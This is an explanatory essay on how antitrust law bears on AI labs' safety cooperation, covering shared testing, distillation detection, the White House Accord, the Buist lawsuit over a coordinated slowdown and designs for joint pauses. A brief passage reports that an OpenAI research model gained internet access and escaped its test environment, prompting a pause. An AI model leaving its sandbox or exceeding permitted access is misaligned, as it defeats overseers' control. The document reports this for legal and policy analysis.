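The turkey producers had allegedly exchanged price data and used it to reduce supply. Rivals learn nothing about next year's prices from a shared jailbreak, but they might learn more from a warning about a dangerous capability. Suppose Google tells the other members that a model it is still training can break into banking software without human help. They can prepare their defences, but they also learn that Google has a strong coding model on the way. An engineer who may use the warning only for safety can't forget it when her company plans its next launch. The European Commission objected to the AdBlue talks because they removed this kind of uncertainty about rivals' plans.

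The Forum's staff could pass on such a warning without naming the company or the model. But the Forum has only six members, so the others might guess who sent it.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models and published the findings. Each could find problems the other had overlooked. As Felstead notes, they tested only models already public, so neither learned much about the other's future products.

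Testing an unreleased model would be more useful, because its developer could fix any faults before customers had access to it. But the rival testing it would see what the model could do, and Felstead warns that the rival might infer commercially sensitive information even if nobody mentioned a price or a launch date. To reduce this risk, the companies could give the work to staff who have no part in product decisions, or to an outside tester.

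AI labs would need some restrictions in order to test each other's models. Anthropic would be reluctant to hand over an unreleased model unless OpenAI promised not to train its own models on that model's answers. That promise looks like an ancillary restraint. A promise by both companies to release nothing until they had finished testing would be much harder to justify, because each could test the other's model without holding back its own. The American joint-research law probably covers the design of common tests, but not an agreement on release dates.

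Felstead thinks that most joint testing and sharing of incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, but other agreements that labs might make alongside this cooperation could raise them. In his example, two labs set a minimum price for their safest models, or agree not to undercut each other, so that they can afford safety research. Labs might also agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplication. Courts would probably treat the first agreement as price fixing and the second as market division, whatever the labs' reasons.

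### The shared detection of model copying

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, which often costs far less than starting from scratch. Developers routinely do this with their own models. The labs call it adversarial when it breaches their terms of service, and they accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale.

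Someone copying AI models can spread requests across accounts at several labs, so that no single lab sees the full pattern. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a think tank's suggestion that labs share details such as suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from and coded versions of their prompts. Sharing these details would reveal something about a lab's customers but little about its next model.

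The labs have commercial as well as security reasons to combat model copying. They fear that cheap imitations will take their customers, and US officials have estimated that copying costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). If the labs succeed, people who want a cheaper model may lose out. The commercial reason might help the labs more in an American court than the security one. A judge could accept the competition argument that companies invest less when others can copy their work, whereas national security is the kind of public benefit that *Professional Engineers* excludes from consideration.

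Legality also depends on what the labs do with the information. Google can decide on its own to close an account after a warning from OpenAI. But if the labs agree to refuse the same customer, they are organising a boycott, which can be illegal per se. Just Security describes another option, in which labs would try to delay copying by releasing their most powerful models only to trusted partners at first. Every lab with a comparable model would have to take part, because a copier needs access to only one such model. This need for joint action could make the plan look like an output restriction.

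### Safety frameworks and the White House Accord

Several labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. The frameworks have a lot in common, but parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement.

The wording of a lab's commitment can still matter. If a lab publishes a promise to hold back a dangerous model for as long as its rivals do the same, the promise resembles Alder's newspaper offer to Birch, and a rival that publishes the same promise in reply may have accepted the offer. A lab avoids this problem by committing to precautions regardless of what others do, though it may then lose business to a less careful competitor.

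An American standards body is also working on a common framework for the risks unique to frontier AI. The Forum's executive director cited the project, INCITS 594, in written testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). If the body's procedures are open and balanced, smaller developers will have more say in the framework than they would in a private agreement among the largest labs.

The White House Accord covers a different group of companies from the Forum. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a voluntary but "morally binding" promise of controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according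 to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

In early December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set January dates for minimum control standards and board reviews.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If that is right, antitrust enforcers have little to worry about, because no company has promised to release less or to release it later. Any company could hire auditors before the deadline, whereas the carmakers in the smog case allegedly agreed that none of them would move early. Minimum standards also leave each lab free to do more, unless the companies let one another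 know that they will do only the minimum, as the German carmakers did.

The companies can't rely on the accord's voluntary status as a defence. An agreement doesn't need legal force to violate Section 1, and a company that signs a voluntary promise can't easily claim that the government ordered it to comply. Official encouragement doesn't guarantee protection from a lawsuit either, as the smog case showed. But because the promise is only moral, a lab presumably can't go to court to make a competitor keep it, which avoids one of the FTC's objections to California's truck partnership.

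A lab that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. If all six labs used the same firm, their results would be easier to compare, but that firm would know about six companies' unreleased models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She has an interest in the answer because her company sells accredited assurance services for AI, but the question is reasonable because the promise depends so heavily on outside checks.

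### One test, organised in two ways

Suppose four labs adopt a common test that every new model must pass before release. It consists of 200 requests for help with a biological weapon, and a model passes if it gives useful help at most twice. Two of the labs, Cedar and Elm, each have a model almost ready. Cedar's model passes on 10 March. Elm's fails because it gives useful help six times, and Elm needs until 20 April to strengthen its safeguards and pass.

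In the first version, the labs publish the test and each runs it on its own models. In the second, a committee of the four labs reviews everyone's results and sets the release dates. The committee decides that Cedar and Elm should both launch on 1 May, so that neither has a reason to rush.

| | Published minimum | Joint committee |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's release | 11 March | 1 May |
| Elm's release | 21 April | 1 May |
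| What rivals learn before a release | Nothing, unless the lab announces it | Test results and launch dates |
| A lab that wants a stricter limit | Can apply one | Can apply one, but can't choose its launch date |
| A start-up outside the group | Can run the test and publish its score | Depends on whether the committee will certify its model |

The published minimum keeps Elm's first attempt off the market, so it carries some antitrust risk. In Europe it might need an exemption, as the washing-machine agreement did. An American judge might treat it as a technical standard and apply the rule of reason, as Judge Breyer did to the AdBlue agreement, or might treat it as a plain promise not to sell certain products. The labs would be safer if each decided separately to use the test.

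A lab that tests its own model could also repeat the test until the model passes by luck. A model that gives useful help with 2% of such requests, twice the permitted rate, would still pass by luck in about 24% of attempts. If its developer ran the test three times with fresh requests and published only the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 55%. The labs would therefore need a rule about repeated attempts, or an outside auditor to enforce one. The auditor could certify each result without telling the other labs about it before the model's release.

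The committee's common launch date keeps Cedar's model off the market for just over seven weeks after it passes. Cedar also knows that Elm can't launch before 1 May, so it can drop any discount it had planned for winning customers early. The best argument for the common date is that it protects Elm from losing customers while it repairs its model, which makes Elm less likely to cut corners. But it also removes much of Elm's reason to finish its safety work promptly. The European truck makers similarly coordinated launch dates, and an American court could well treat the committee's decision as an output restriction that is illegal per se.

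In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that each lab sign its own contract with the same outside auditor, who would test all their frontier models. If one lab's model failed, the auditor would notify the others, and they would also have to pause certain work. Felstead thinks this may operate like a joint limit on output, because one lab's failure holds back another's product. An independent auditor with objective tests would give the labs a better argument that courts should apply the rule of reason. The labs could remove much of the remaining antitrust risk by having the auditor require a pause only from the lab whose model failed, but they would then lose the protection Alaga and Schuett wanted against a similar danger in other labs' models.

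### Who might be shut out

A test that the largest labs can easily afford may be a serious burden for a small lab. A $500,000 audit would add 0.05% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 10% to the cost of a $5 million one. The small lab may also have had no say in choosing the test. Just Security points out that neither start-ups nor SpaceX's AI business belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers, but until it does, those developers may learn about a common weakness later than its members.

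A safety standard might also exclude most open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, if it required every model to remain safe after modification. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter out dangerous requests, but users who download a model can run it without filters and cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse such requests.

That requirement might address a real danger and also remove some of the large labs' cheapest competitors. As in *Allied Tube*, a court would probably consider how the labs reached their decision. Labs that want their standard to survive a challenge should let independent experts and open-weight developers help set it, and be able to show evidence for each requirement.

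Madhavi Singh, writing for ProMarket, raises similar concerns about Project Glasswing. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of security flaws, to the public. Under the project, it gave more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access solely to find and fix flaws in important systems. Singh points out that Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors had the same chance, and that the consortium included the security company CrowdStrike but left out many smaller firms. She argues that the arrangement could amount to a joint refusal to deal, and that the members' shared "best practices" could become industry standards that keep newcomers out.

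The refusal-to-deal argument depends on who chose the members. Anthropic can usually decide alone who may use its product, so a plaintiff would have to show that the members had agreed to exclude others. Singh treats the exclusion as a collective decision, whereas Just Security describes Anthropic as granting access to partners it trusted. Singh's concern about best practices applies either way, because companies that share technical advice every week could develop a common standard without voting on one.

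Singh also recalls that OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early model, as potentially too dangerous, and that the large-scale harm OpenAI feared did not follow its release. The security flaws that Mythos found are much stronger evidence of danger. But a lab's warning can still serve its commercial interests, which is a reason to have someone else check it.

### Has antitrust fear stopped safety work?

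Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield wrote an early law-review article, in 2021, on reconciling competition law with cooperation between AI developers. Felstead's more recent work on American law is fairly reassuring about joint testing, but he argues that uncertainty may deter labs even from cooperation that a court would allow. The cost and publicity of an investigation could outweigh what a lab expects to gain from helping its rivals.

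The best evidence for this is Meserole's testimony to Congress about model copying, quoted in Just Security. He said that the Forum's members had to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify copying, and that because of antitrust concerns they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This fits the reports from April, which described shared detection but no joint response. Meserole was in a position to know, and he described a specific discussion that had not taken place. But he was also asking for clearer guidance, and the discussion would have concerned the labs' profits as well as public safety.

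The evidence that antitrust fears have limited the testing of models is weaker. Felstead suggests that these fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models, but the two companies also had an obvious commercial reason to keep their unreleased models secret. Just Security reports that, off the record, employees of leading labs often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns. The article, written by people who helped to develop a bill that would protect such cooperation, acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also hinder it.

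Antitrust law has probably delayed information sharing somewhat. The Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to share safety information, but its members didn't sign an agreement to do so until March 2025, after working with experts and lawyers for about a year on its scope and legal protections. They would have needed some of that time anyway to protect trade secrets and keep dangerous information secure.

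Smaller losses, such as a warning that a researcher never sends, are harder to detect because nobody records them. A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects three other companies' models may need a lawyer's approval before contacting them. Just Security argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to give general permission, and that a busy researcher may not bother to ask.

The labs could have tried to reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. Felstead wrote in late 2025 that no lab had yet done so, though nothing seemed to prevent them. He suspects they feared that the Department would decline to state its intentions, which would leave them no better protected and might draw its attention to their plans.

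## A joint slowdown of AI development and the lawsuit against it

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it the same day, and within a week four subscribers had sued all four companies. The labs' earlier cooperation on testing and information left each of them free to launch when it liked. A coordinated slowdown, an agreement between rival developers to limit how fast they build or release more capable models, would take away some of that freedom.

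### Early schemes for slowing down together

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safer rival. It gave as a typical trigger the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and left the details to case-by-case agreements. That would end a race by having one lab withdraw. Under later proposals, all the labs would continue developing AI, but more slowly.

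The usual reason for a joint slowdown is that a lab that stops alone loses ground and may not make anyone safer. Felstead quotes *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, in which Amanda Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, where all the labs would be better off if they cooperated but each thinks it is in its own interest not to. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

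Alaga and Schuett tried to solve this with a scheme that starts from test results. The common auditor they suggested is one version of it, but the steps are much the same in each:

1. Someone tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and try to reduce it.
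5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

Anthropic took up the idea in 2026, when its in-house institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help. According to Felstead, the company wrote that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

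### The July petition and the September essay

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing progress. They did not promise to slow anything themselves. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*).

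The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. They were only making a request to a government, which is about the safest form a joint statement can take. Another signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, went further, commenting that labs should begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

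*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the petition: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei added that progress would still seem fast. He had come to think that spending more on safety was not enough, and that safety work needed time to catch up. He also saw the legal difficulty and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), suggested that the government mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them by granting a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations.

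The plaintiffs' case depends on what happened over the next three days. This timeline follows two accounts of their complaint, Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, and Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*:

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September, morning | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Calls for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the rate of progress |
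| About an hour later | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" |
| Same day | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier"; commits OpenAI to the first step of the plan |
| Same day | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Calls the essay the right path and links it to a standards body he had proposed in July |
| 14 September | Sam Altman | Progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be"; OpenAI need not wait for an exemption |
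| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief | OpenAI has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks |

### The complaint

Four plaintiffs filed *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* on 18 September in the Northern District of California, the federal court that had dismissed the American AdBlue suits. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the four plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

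The complaint contains a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs say that rivals who agree to slow the improvement of their products are restricting output and quality. They want a jury trial, treble damages and an injunction to stop the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs complain that the companies went ahead without either regulation or an exemption from Congress. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for either one, and they don't accuse the executives of inventing the danger. Fortune reports that their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even said AI "could kill us all" if companies control its safety through "private self-serving agreements".

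By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded and no judge had ruled on the claim. According to Levine, OpenAI must respond by 14 October and the others by 15 October. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, is due on 23 December.

### Was there an agreement?

Nobody is likely to dispute what the executives said, so the argument will be about what they meant. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that their complaint relies on named executives' statements and press reports, and has no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

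*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs, because Altman's first reply looks much like Birch's public acceptance of Alder's offer to hold back its burner. A court might take the exchange seriously even though Amodei and Altman settled no details.

The labs can argue that people often agree with an essay without agreeing to do anything. In the quoted statements, nobody said how much progress should slow, which models a limit would cover or when it would start. Altman said that OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, which sounds more like giving the public evidence of safety than delaying a model. If the first step of Amodei's plan was something each lab could sensibly do alone, OpenAI's promise to take it is weak evidence of a pact to slow down.

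The evidence also differs between the defendants. It is strongest against OpenAI, because Altman endorsed the proposal and committed his company to part of it. It is weaker against SpaceXAI, because Musk wrote only three words and Lehane did not name the company among those already working together. Google could argue that Hassabis, the co-founder of its AI laboratory, was supporting a standards body and doesn't set policy for the whole company. But Section 1 requires only two parties, so the case could continue against Anthropic and OpenAI even if the judge dismissed it against the others.

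Endorsing the same cause is not enough by itself, and the plaintiffs seem to accept this, since they did not sue Meta even though its chief scientist signed the July petition.

The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he understood the plan as coordination between rivals, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows OpenAI intended to proceed anyway. The inference about Amodei is unfair. Companies should ask whether the law allows something, and a court that treated the question as a confession would discourage others from asking. Altman's remark could mean that he was willing to take the legal risk, or that he thought the work he had in mind was already legal.

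The companies' private discussions may matter more than their public statements. The plaintiffs allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July. If its members discussed how to test for dangerous behaviour, the companies can say they have cooperated in this way for years. If they compared training schedules or discussed how long to hold back a model, the vagueness of the public statements would matter much less. The plaintiffs can demand records of the meetings only if the case survives a motion to dismiss, so the judge will probably have to decide whether the public exchange is enough to justify giving them access.

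### Which rule would apply

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, they will want the court to condemn it per se as an output restriction. Felstead quotes a Supreme Court case about college sport, *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, which grouped such restrictions with price fixing.

The labs could still sell as many subscriptions as they liked, however, and their models would just improve more slowly. The labs can also argue that the slowdown might be better for buyers overall, the same argument that led Judge Breyer to apply the rule of reason to the AdBlue agreement. A business may prefer to wait three months for a model that does not leak its confidential files or delete its work.

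The plaintiffs have a good reply. The carmakers could say that they gave up cleaner exhaust to get more boot space, whereas Altman said explicitly that progress should be slower than it could be. The plaintiffs could also cite Amodei, who wrote that Anthropic had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". If customers prefer safer AI, a lab has its own reason to finish the tests before launching, and doesn't need its rivals to promise the same.

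On the present facts, a court seems more likely to apply the rule of reason, because judges have no experience with exchanges of posts about the pace of AI research. They would find a signed schedule of release dates much more familiar.

The plaintiffs would then have to show that the four companies have market power. The companies could point to Meta and to Chinese developers as alternatives, but the labs' own statements make this defence harder to make. The petition describes strong pressure not to slow down alone, and according to the complaint, Amodei's essay presented coordination as a way to slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If each lab would lose customers by slowing down alone but not by slowing down together, competition between them was protecting customers, and the agreement would remove that protection.

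The companies would next have to show that the slowdown benefits competition. Under *Professional Engineers*, they could not rely on the argument that it saves the public from catastrophe. They might argue that proof of safety makes customers more willing to buy AI, which is plausible for banks and hospitals. That argument supports common tests and published results. It gives less support to a limit on speed, since a lab that passed the tests quickly could reassure its customers just as well.

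### What subscribers may have lost

The subscribers say they are paying the same price for a worse product, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They argue that a subscription buys access to a lab's best models and to continuing improvements, so it is worth less when those improvements come more slowly. In most price-fixing cases, the victims instead paid more for the same product.

Suppose that improvements make a subscription worth an extra $1 a month to its owner with every month that passes, and that an agreement cuts the rate of improvement by half. The loss starts at nothing and grows:

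loss = ½ × monthly gain in value × share of the gain lost × months²

After a year, the subscriber has lost $36 (½ × 1 × 0.5 × 144). For 10 million subscribers, the total loss is $360 million, or $1.08 billion after trebling. But on 18 September the alleged agreement was only six days old, and by the same formula each subscriber had lost about one cent. Even that is too high, because a change in research plans takes months to affect the models on sale.

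The plaintiffs concede this timing problem, according to Levine, but argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release products. This argument supports their request for an injunction more than their claim for damages, because the Clayton Act lets a private party ask a court to prevent a threatened loss. They would still have to show that the threat is real, which is harder when the agreement is vague.

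If the plaintiffs waited a year, they would have more progress to measure but still wouldn't know how much there would have been without the agreement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, the tasks would be eight times as long after a year. If they were only four times as long, the plaintiffs could blame the agreement, while the labs could blame a shortage of chips, a failed research idea or a safety fault that one of them had to repair. Progress might even speed up after September, in which case the plaintiffs would have to prove that it would have been faster still without the agreement.

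The ability to complete longer tasks is also worth very different amounts to different subscribers. A programmer who gives a model a day's work at a time may gain hundreds of dollars a month from the next version, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may not notice it. This matters because, to certify the proposed class, a court must find that questions common to all subscribers outweigh their individual differences. The labs could also argue that subscribers did not lose the full value of a better model, because they would have paid more for it.

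The plaintiffs have one advantage over many people who have sued over technology agreements, including the farmers with smog-damaged crops, because they buy directly from the companies they accuse. But direct customers have usually accepted terms of service, and if those require private arbitration, a lab may try to keep the dispute out of court. In another Californian case, reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of making OpenAI depend on its cloud computing. The judge refused to send them to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim. Microsoft was OpenAI's supplier, so the arbitration ruling may not help subscribers whose contract is with the defendant.

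An injunction would probably do less than either side claims. A judge can forbid companies to agree on a pace, as the smog decree forbade carmakers to agree on an installation date, but is very unlikely to order Anthropic to make its next model more capable by a deadline. Each lab could still slow down on its own. The order would have to be precise, because a general ban on discussing the speed of development might also stop one lab from warning another that a planned training method is dangerous.

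The proposal may have changed by the time a judge considers an injunction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles, including outside testing, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Neither legislation nor Anthropic's own precautions require an agreement between competitors, so both are much easier to defend under antitrust law than the coordination Amodei had called for in September, whatever his reasons for the change.

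### OpenAI's pause in September

Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI, one of the defendants, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It was the second such pause, as Fortune reported in a headline at the time.

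OpenAI paused training unilaterally, without any agreement with rivals. Its model had got out of its test environment, which gave the company an obvious reason to stop regardless of what Google or Anthropic were doing. It also resumed within two weeks, which fits a repair better than a plan to slow the industry. The plaintiffs might still call the pause the first result of the alleged pact, since it came eight days after Altman endorsed the essay.

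The same pause would look different if OpenAI had first got Anthropic to promise not to launch anything until it was over. The reason for stopping would be just as good, and OpenAI could bear the pause more easily, but Anthropic's customers would be waiting because of a fault in OpenAI's model.

The episode weakens the claim that no lab can stop alone without falling behind, but only for short stops. Eleven days is about 3% of a year. A lab that stopped for six months might never recover its position. Anthropic argued in its essay on self-improvement that a lone pause would mostly change which company was in front.

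### Three ways to pause

Cedar and Elm, the two labs from the earlier example, each fear a model that can do AI research without human help, and each has a model that may be only months away from that ability.

In the first version, Cedar tests its model on 1 March, doesn't like the result and stops for 90 days. Elm carries on. The companies have not agreed to anything, so Section 1 and Article 101 don't apply. If Elm reads about the test and stops its own work because it is frightened too, that is parallel conduct and still lawful. But Elm may instead launch in April, take Cedar's customers and create the danger Cedar hoped to avoid.

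In the second version, Cedar announces in January that it will stop for 90 days if any lab's model passes a certain test, provided Elm promises the same. In February Elm publishes a matching promise. On 1 March both stop. By then they have an agreement, though they never signed anything. Anthropic's statement that it expected to pause if others verifiably did so is fairly close to Cedar's announcement, but vaguer, because it described an expectation and named no test or date. If a rival answered it with a similar statement, a judge would face the same question as in *Buist*.

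In the third version, the labs sign a contract, so there is no doubt that they agreed. The contract defines the test, requires both labs to stop when either fails it, lets inspectors check that their computers are idle, and penalizes a lab that cheats. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove the agreement's existence and terms in court.

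Whether the labs need the third version depends on how much each would gain by running ahead while the other pauses. Suppose a joint pause is worth $6 billion to Cedar, counting both profit and the danger avoided. A race in which neither lab pauses is worth $3 billion to it, and pausing alone is worth nothing. If running ahead while Elm pauses would be worth $5 billion, Cedar will prefer to pause as long as it believes Elm will too, and matching announcements may be enough. If running ahead would be worth $8 billion, Cedar will be tempted to break its word, and Elm knows it. In that case, only inspections and penalties will keep the labs to the agreement.

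The members of a price cartel also face the second set of numbers, because each does best when the others keep their prices high and it secretly cuts its own. So the labs' collective action problem doesn't show that they deserve help escaping it. Customers benefit when cooperation in a cartel breaks down, so the labs have to show that everyone else would suffer if their own cooperation did.

They also face a trade-off in how many labs should sign. A pause might work if it covered every leading developer, but customers would then have nowhere else to go. One that covered only 6% of the market would raise few legal objections and achieve almost nothing. To limit the damage, an agreement could apply only to the dangerous capability, let the labs keep selling their existing models and improve them in other ways, give the decision to an independent tester, and end on a fixed date unless the tester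 found that the danger remained. An American court might then apply the rule of reason, but it could still find that the labs had promised not to compete on what matters most to their customers.

### How EU law would classify a signed pause

The European Commission would probably treat the third version as a restriction by object, as it did the AdBlue pact. The labs would reply that their agreement aimed to prevent harm, and that this aim casts doubt on whether it was harmful by nature. The Commission's guidelines leave room for that argument in sustainability agreements, but they were not written with AI in mind. The *Wouters* exception would not help the labs if the Commission found a restriction by object.

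That leaves Article 101(3), under which the labs could at least present their case. Its second condition requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. If an AI system could cause a worldwide disaster, a pause would help meet this condition because subscribers are among the people at risk, whereas cleaner air in one city does little for a car buyer in another. If we value preventing one death at $10 million, a pause would make up for the $36 a subscriber lost in a year by reducing that subscriber's own risk of dying by about one in 280,000. However, the labs would have to provide evidence for the reduction, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than one in 280,000.

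The pause would also have to be indispensable. The labs could argue that one lab stopping by itself doesn't work, which is a better argument than the carmakers had, since any of them could have fitted a small tank on its own. But the labs would have to justify each term separately, and a common restart date might not be necessary even if a common test was. The last condition, that the agreement must not eliminate competition, would be easier to meet if the pause was short and the labs kept competing on price and on their existing products. An open-ended halt by every leading developer would probably fail.

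The pause differs most clearly from the AdBlue pact in its purpose. The carmakers wanted small, cheap and convenient tanks, and the law already dealt with the danger from exhaust, at least on paper. The labs say they want time to deal with a danger that no regulator has yet controlled.

The labs were also more open than the carmakers. The carmakers' association had discussed small tanks in public, but apparently not the understanding on over-fulfilment. Amodei published the central idea under his own name and asked for government involvement. Openness lets customers, regulators and excluded competitors object before an agreement takes effect, though it is not a defence. The alleged working group would deserve less credit for openness if its discussions went beyond what the executives had said in public.

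In the economists' model of the AdBlue cartel, carmakers and car buyers gained while the people who breathed the exhaust lost. An AI slowdown would instead leave subscribers somewhat worse off and, if the danger is real and the pause reduces it, protect people who don't subscribe. The labs could gain from both greater safety and weaker competition.

Critics concentrate on that second gain. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A leader does benefit if every company keeps its place, but that can't be the whole explanation. Altman endorsed the plan when his company was behind, and a company that is behind would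 normally want the race to continue. A limit on the most capable models, however, would bind the leader first and give the others time to catch up. All the labs might also welcome a chance to spend less on computers. A European authority would therefore want to know how much each lab expected to save, and whether the agreement required the labs to spend any of the savings on the safety work meant to justify the delay.

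## Government approval, exemption or guidance

Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in September 2026, but no federal official could have granted it alone, because exemptions come from Congress. Courts read those exemptions narrowly. A government has other ways to protect companies that hold back a product together, but each has conditions that AI labs may struggle to meet. More familiar signs of official support, such as a friendly letter or a White House ceremony, don't stop private lawsuits.

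### The oil companies' unofficial approval

In the early 1930s American refiners made more gasoline than they could sell, and small refiners dumped the surplus at very low prices. Congress passed a recovery law in 1933 that let industries adopt codes of conduct and exempted what the codes allowed from antitrust law. In 1935 the major oil companies each began to buy surplus gasoline from chosen small refiners, known in the trade as "dancing partners", to keep it from pushing down prices. Federal officials had encouraged efforts to stabilise prices, and some knew about the buying.

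The Supreme Court struck down the recovery law in May 1935, but the companies went on buying. The Justice Department prosecuted them, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). The Court held that the buying programmes had no immunity, even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them". Congress had specified how an industry could obtain immunity, and the companies had never received the formal approval that the law required. Any approval would have ended with the law anyway.

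Official support may still make a prosecutor less willing to bring charges, but it gives a company no defence against a customer who sues. The President signed the White House Accord on AI safety, but no statute grants antitrust immunity on the basis of that signature.

### Exemptions passed by Congress

A statutory exemption is the most secure protection because it binds both the agencies and private plaintiffs. Congress can also extend it to state antitrust law. But it protects only the conduct it covers, and when coverage is unclear, judges tend to rule against the companies.

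A 1922 law lets farmers market their crops together through cooperatives and even agree on a price, but in 2011 a federal judge in Idaho concluded that it does not let potato growers agree to plant less. An exemption that let AI labs discuss safety might similarly fail to protect a joint decision to train fewer models.

Congress often attaches conditions to antitrust exemptions. The exemption for insurers applies only to the extent that state law regulates their business, and it does not cover boycotts. In a 2015 cybersecurity law, Congress let companies exchange information about computer threats without antitrust liability, initially for ten years, but expressly left price fixing and market division illegal. The labs' exchange of jailbreaks is close to what Congress meant to protect in that law, but a joint limit on training is not.

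A 2006 law on pandemics is a closer model for a slowdown. It allowed the health secretary to call meetings of competing companies about vaccines and other countermeasures, and protected the companies from antitrust liability for taking part. To carry out any agreement, they needed a separate exemption from the Attorney General, which lasted for up to three years. Congress could treat AI labs the same way, letting them meet under supervision to discuss a common trigger for a pause, but requiring a second approval before any lab stopped work because of it.

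### Regulation that compels

If a law requires every lab to hold back a model until an inspector has tested it, the labs don't need an agreement to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply when each lab separately obeys the law. The law would also bind start-ups founded later.

Companies are protected only for conduct the government requires. The Commission fined the European truck makers for agreeing not to meet emission deadlines early, even though they all faced the same deadlines. Suppose a regulator requires a 30-day test before release, and Cedar and Elm, the two labs from the earlier examples, agree to wait 60 days. The rule would be a defence only for the first 30 days.

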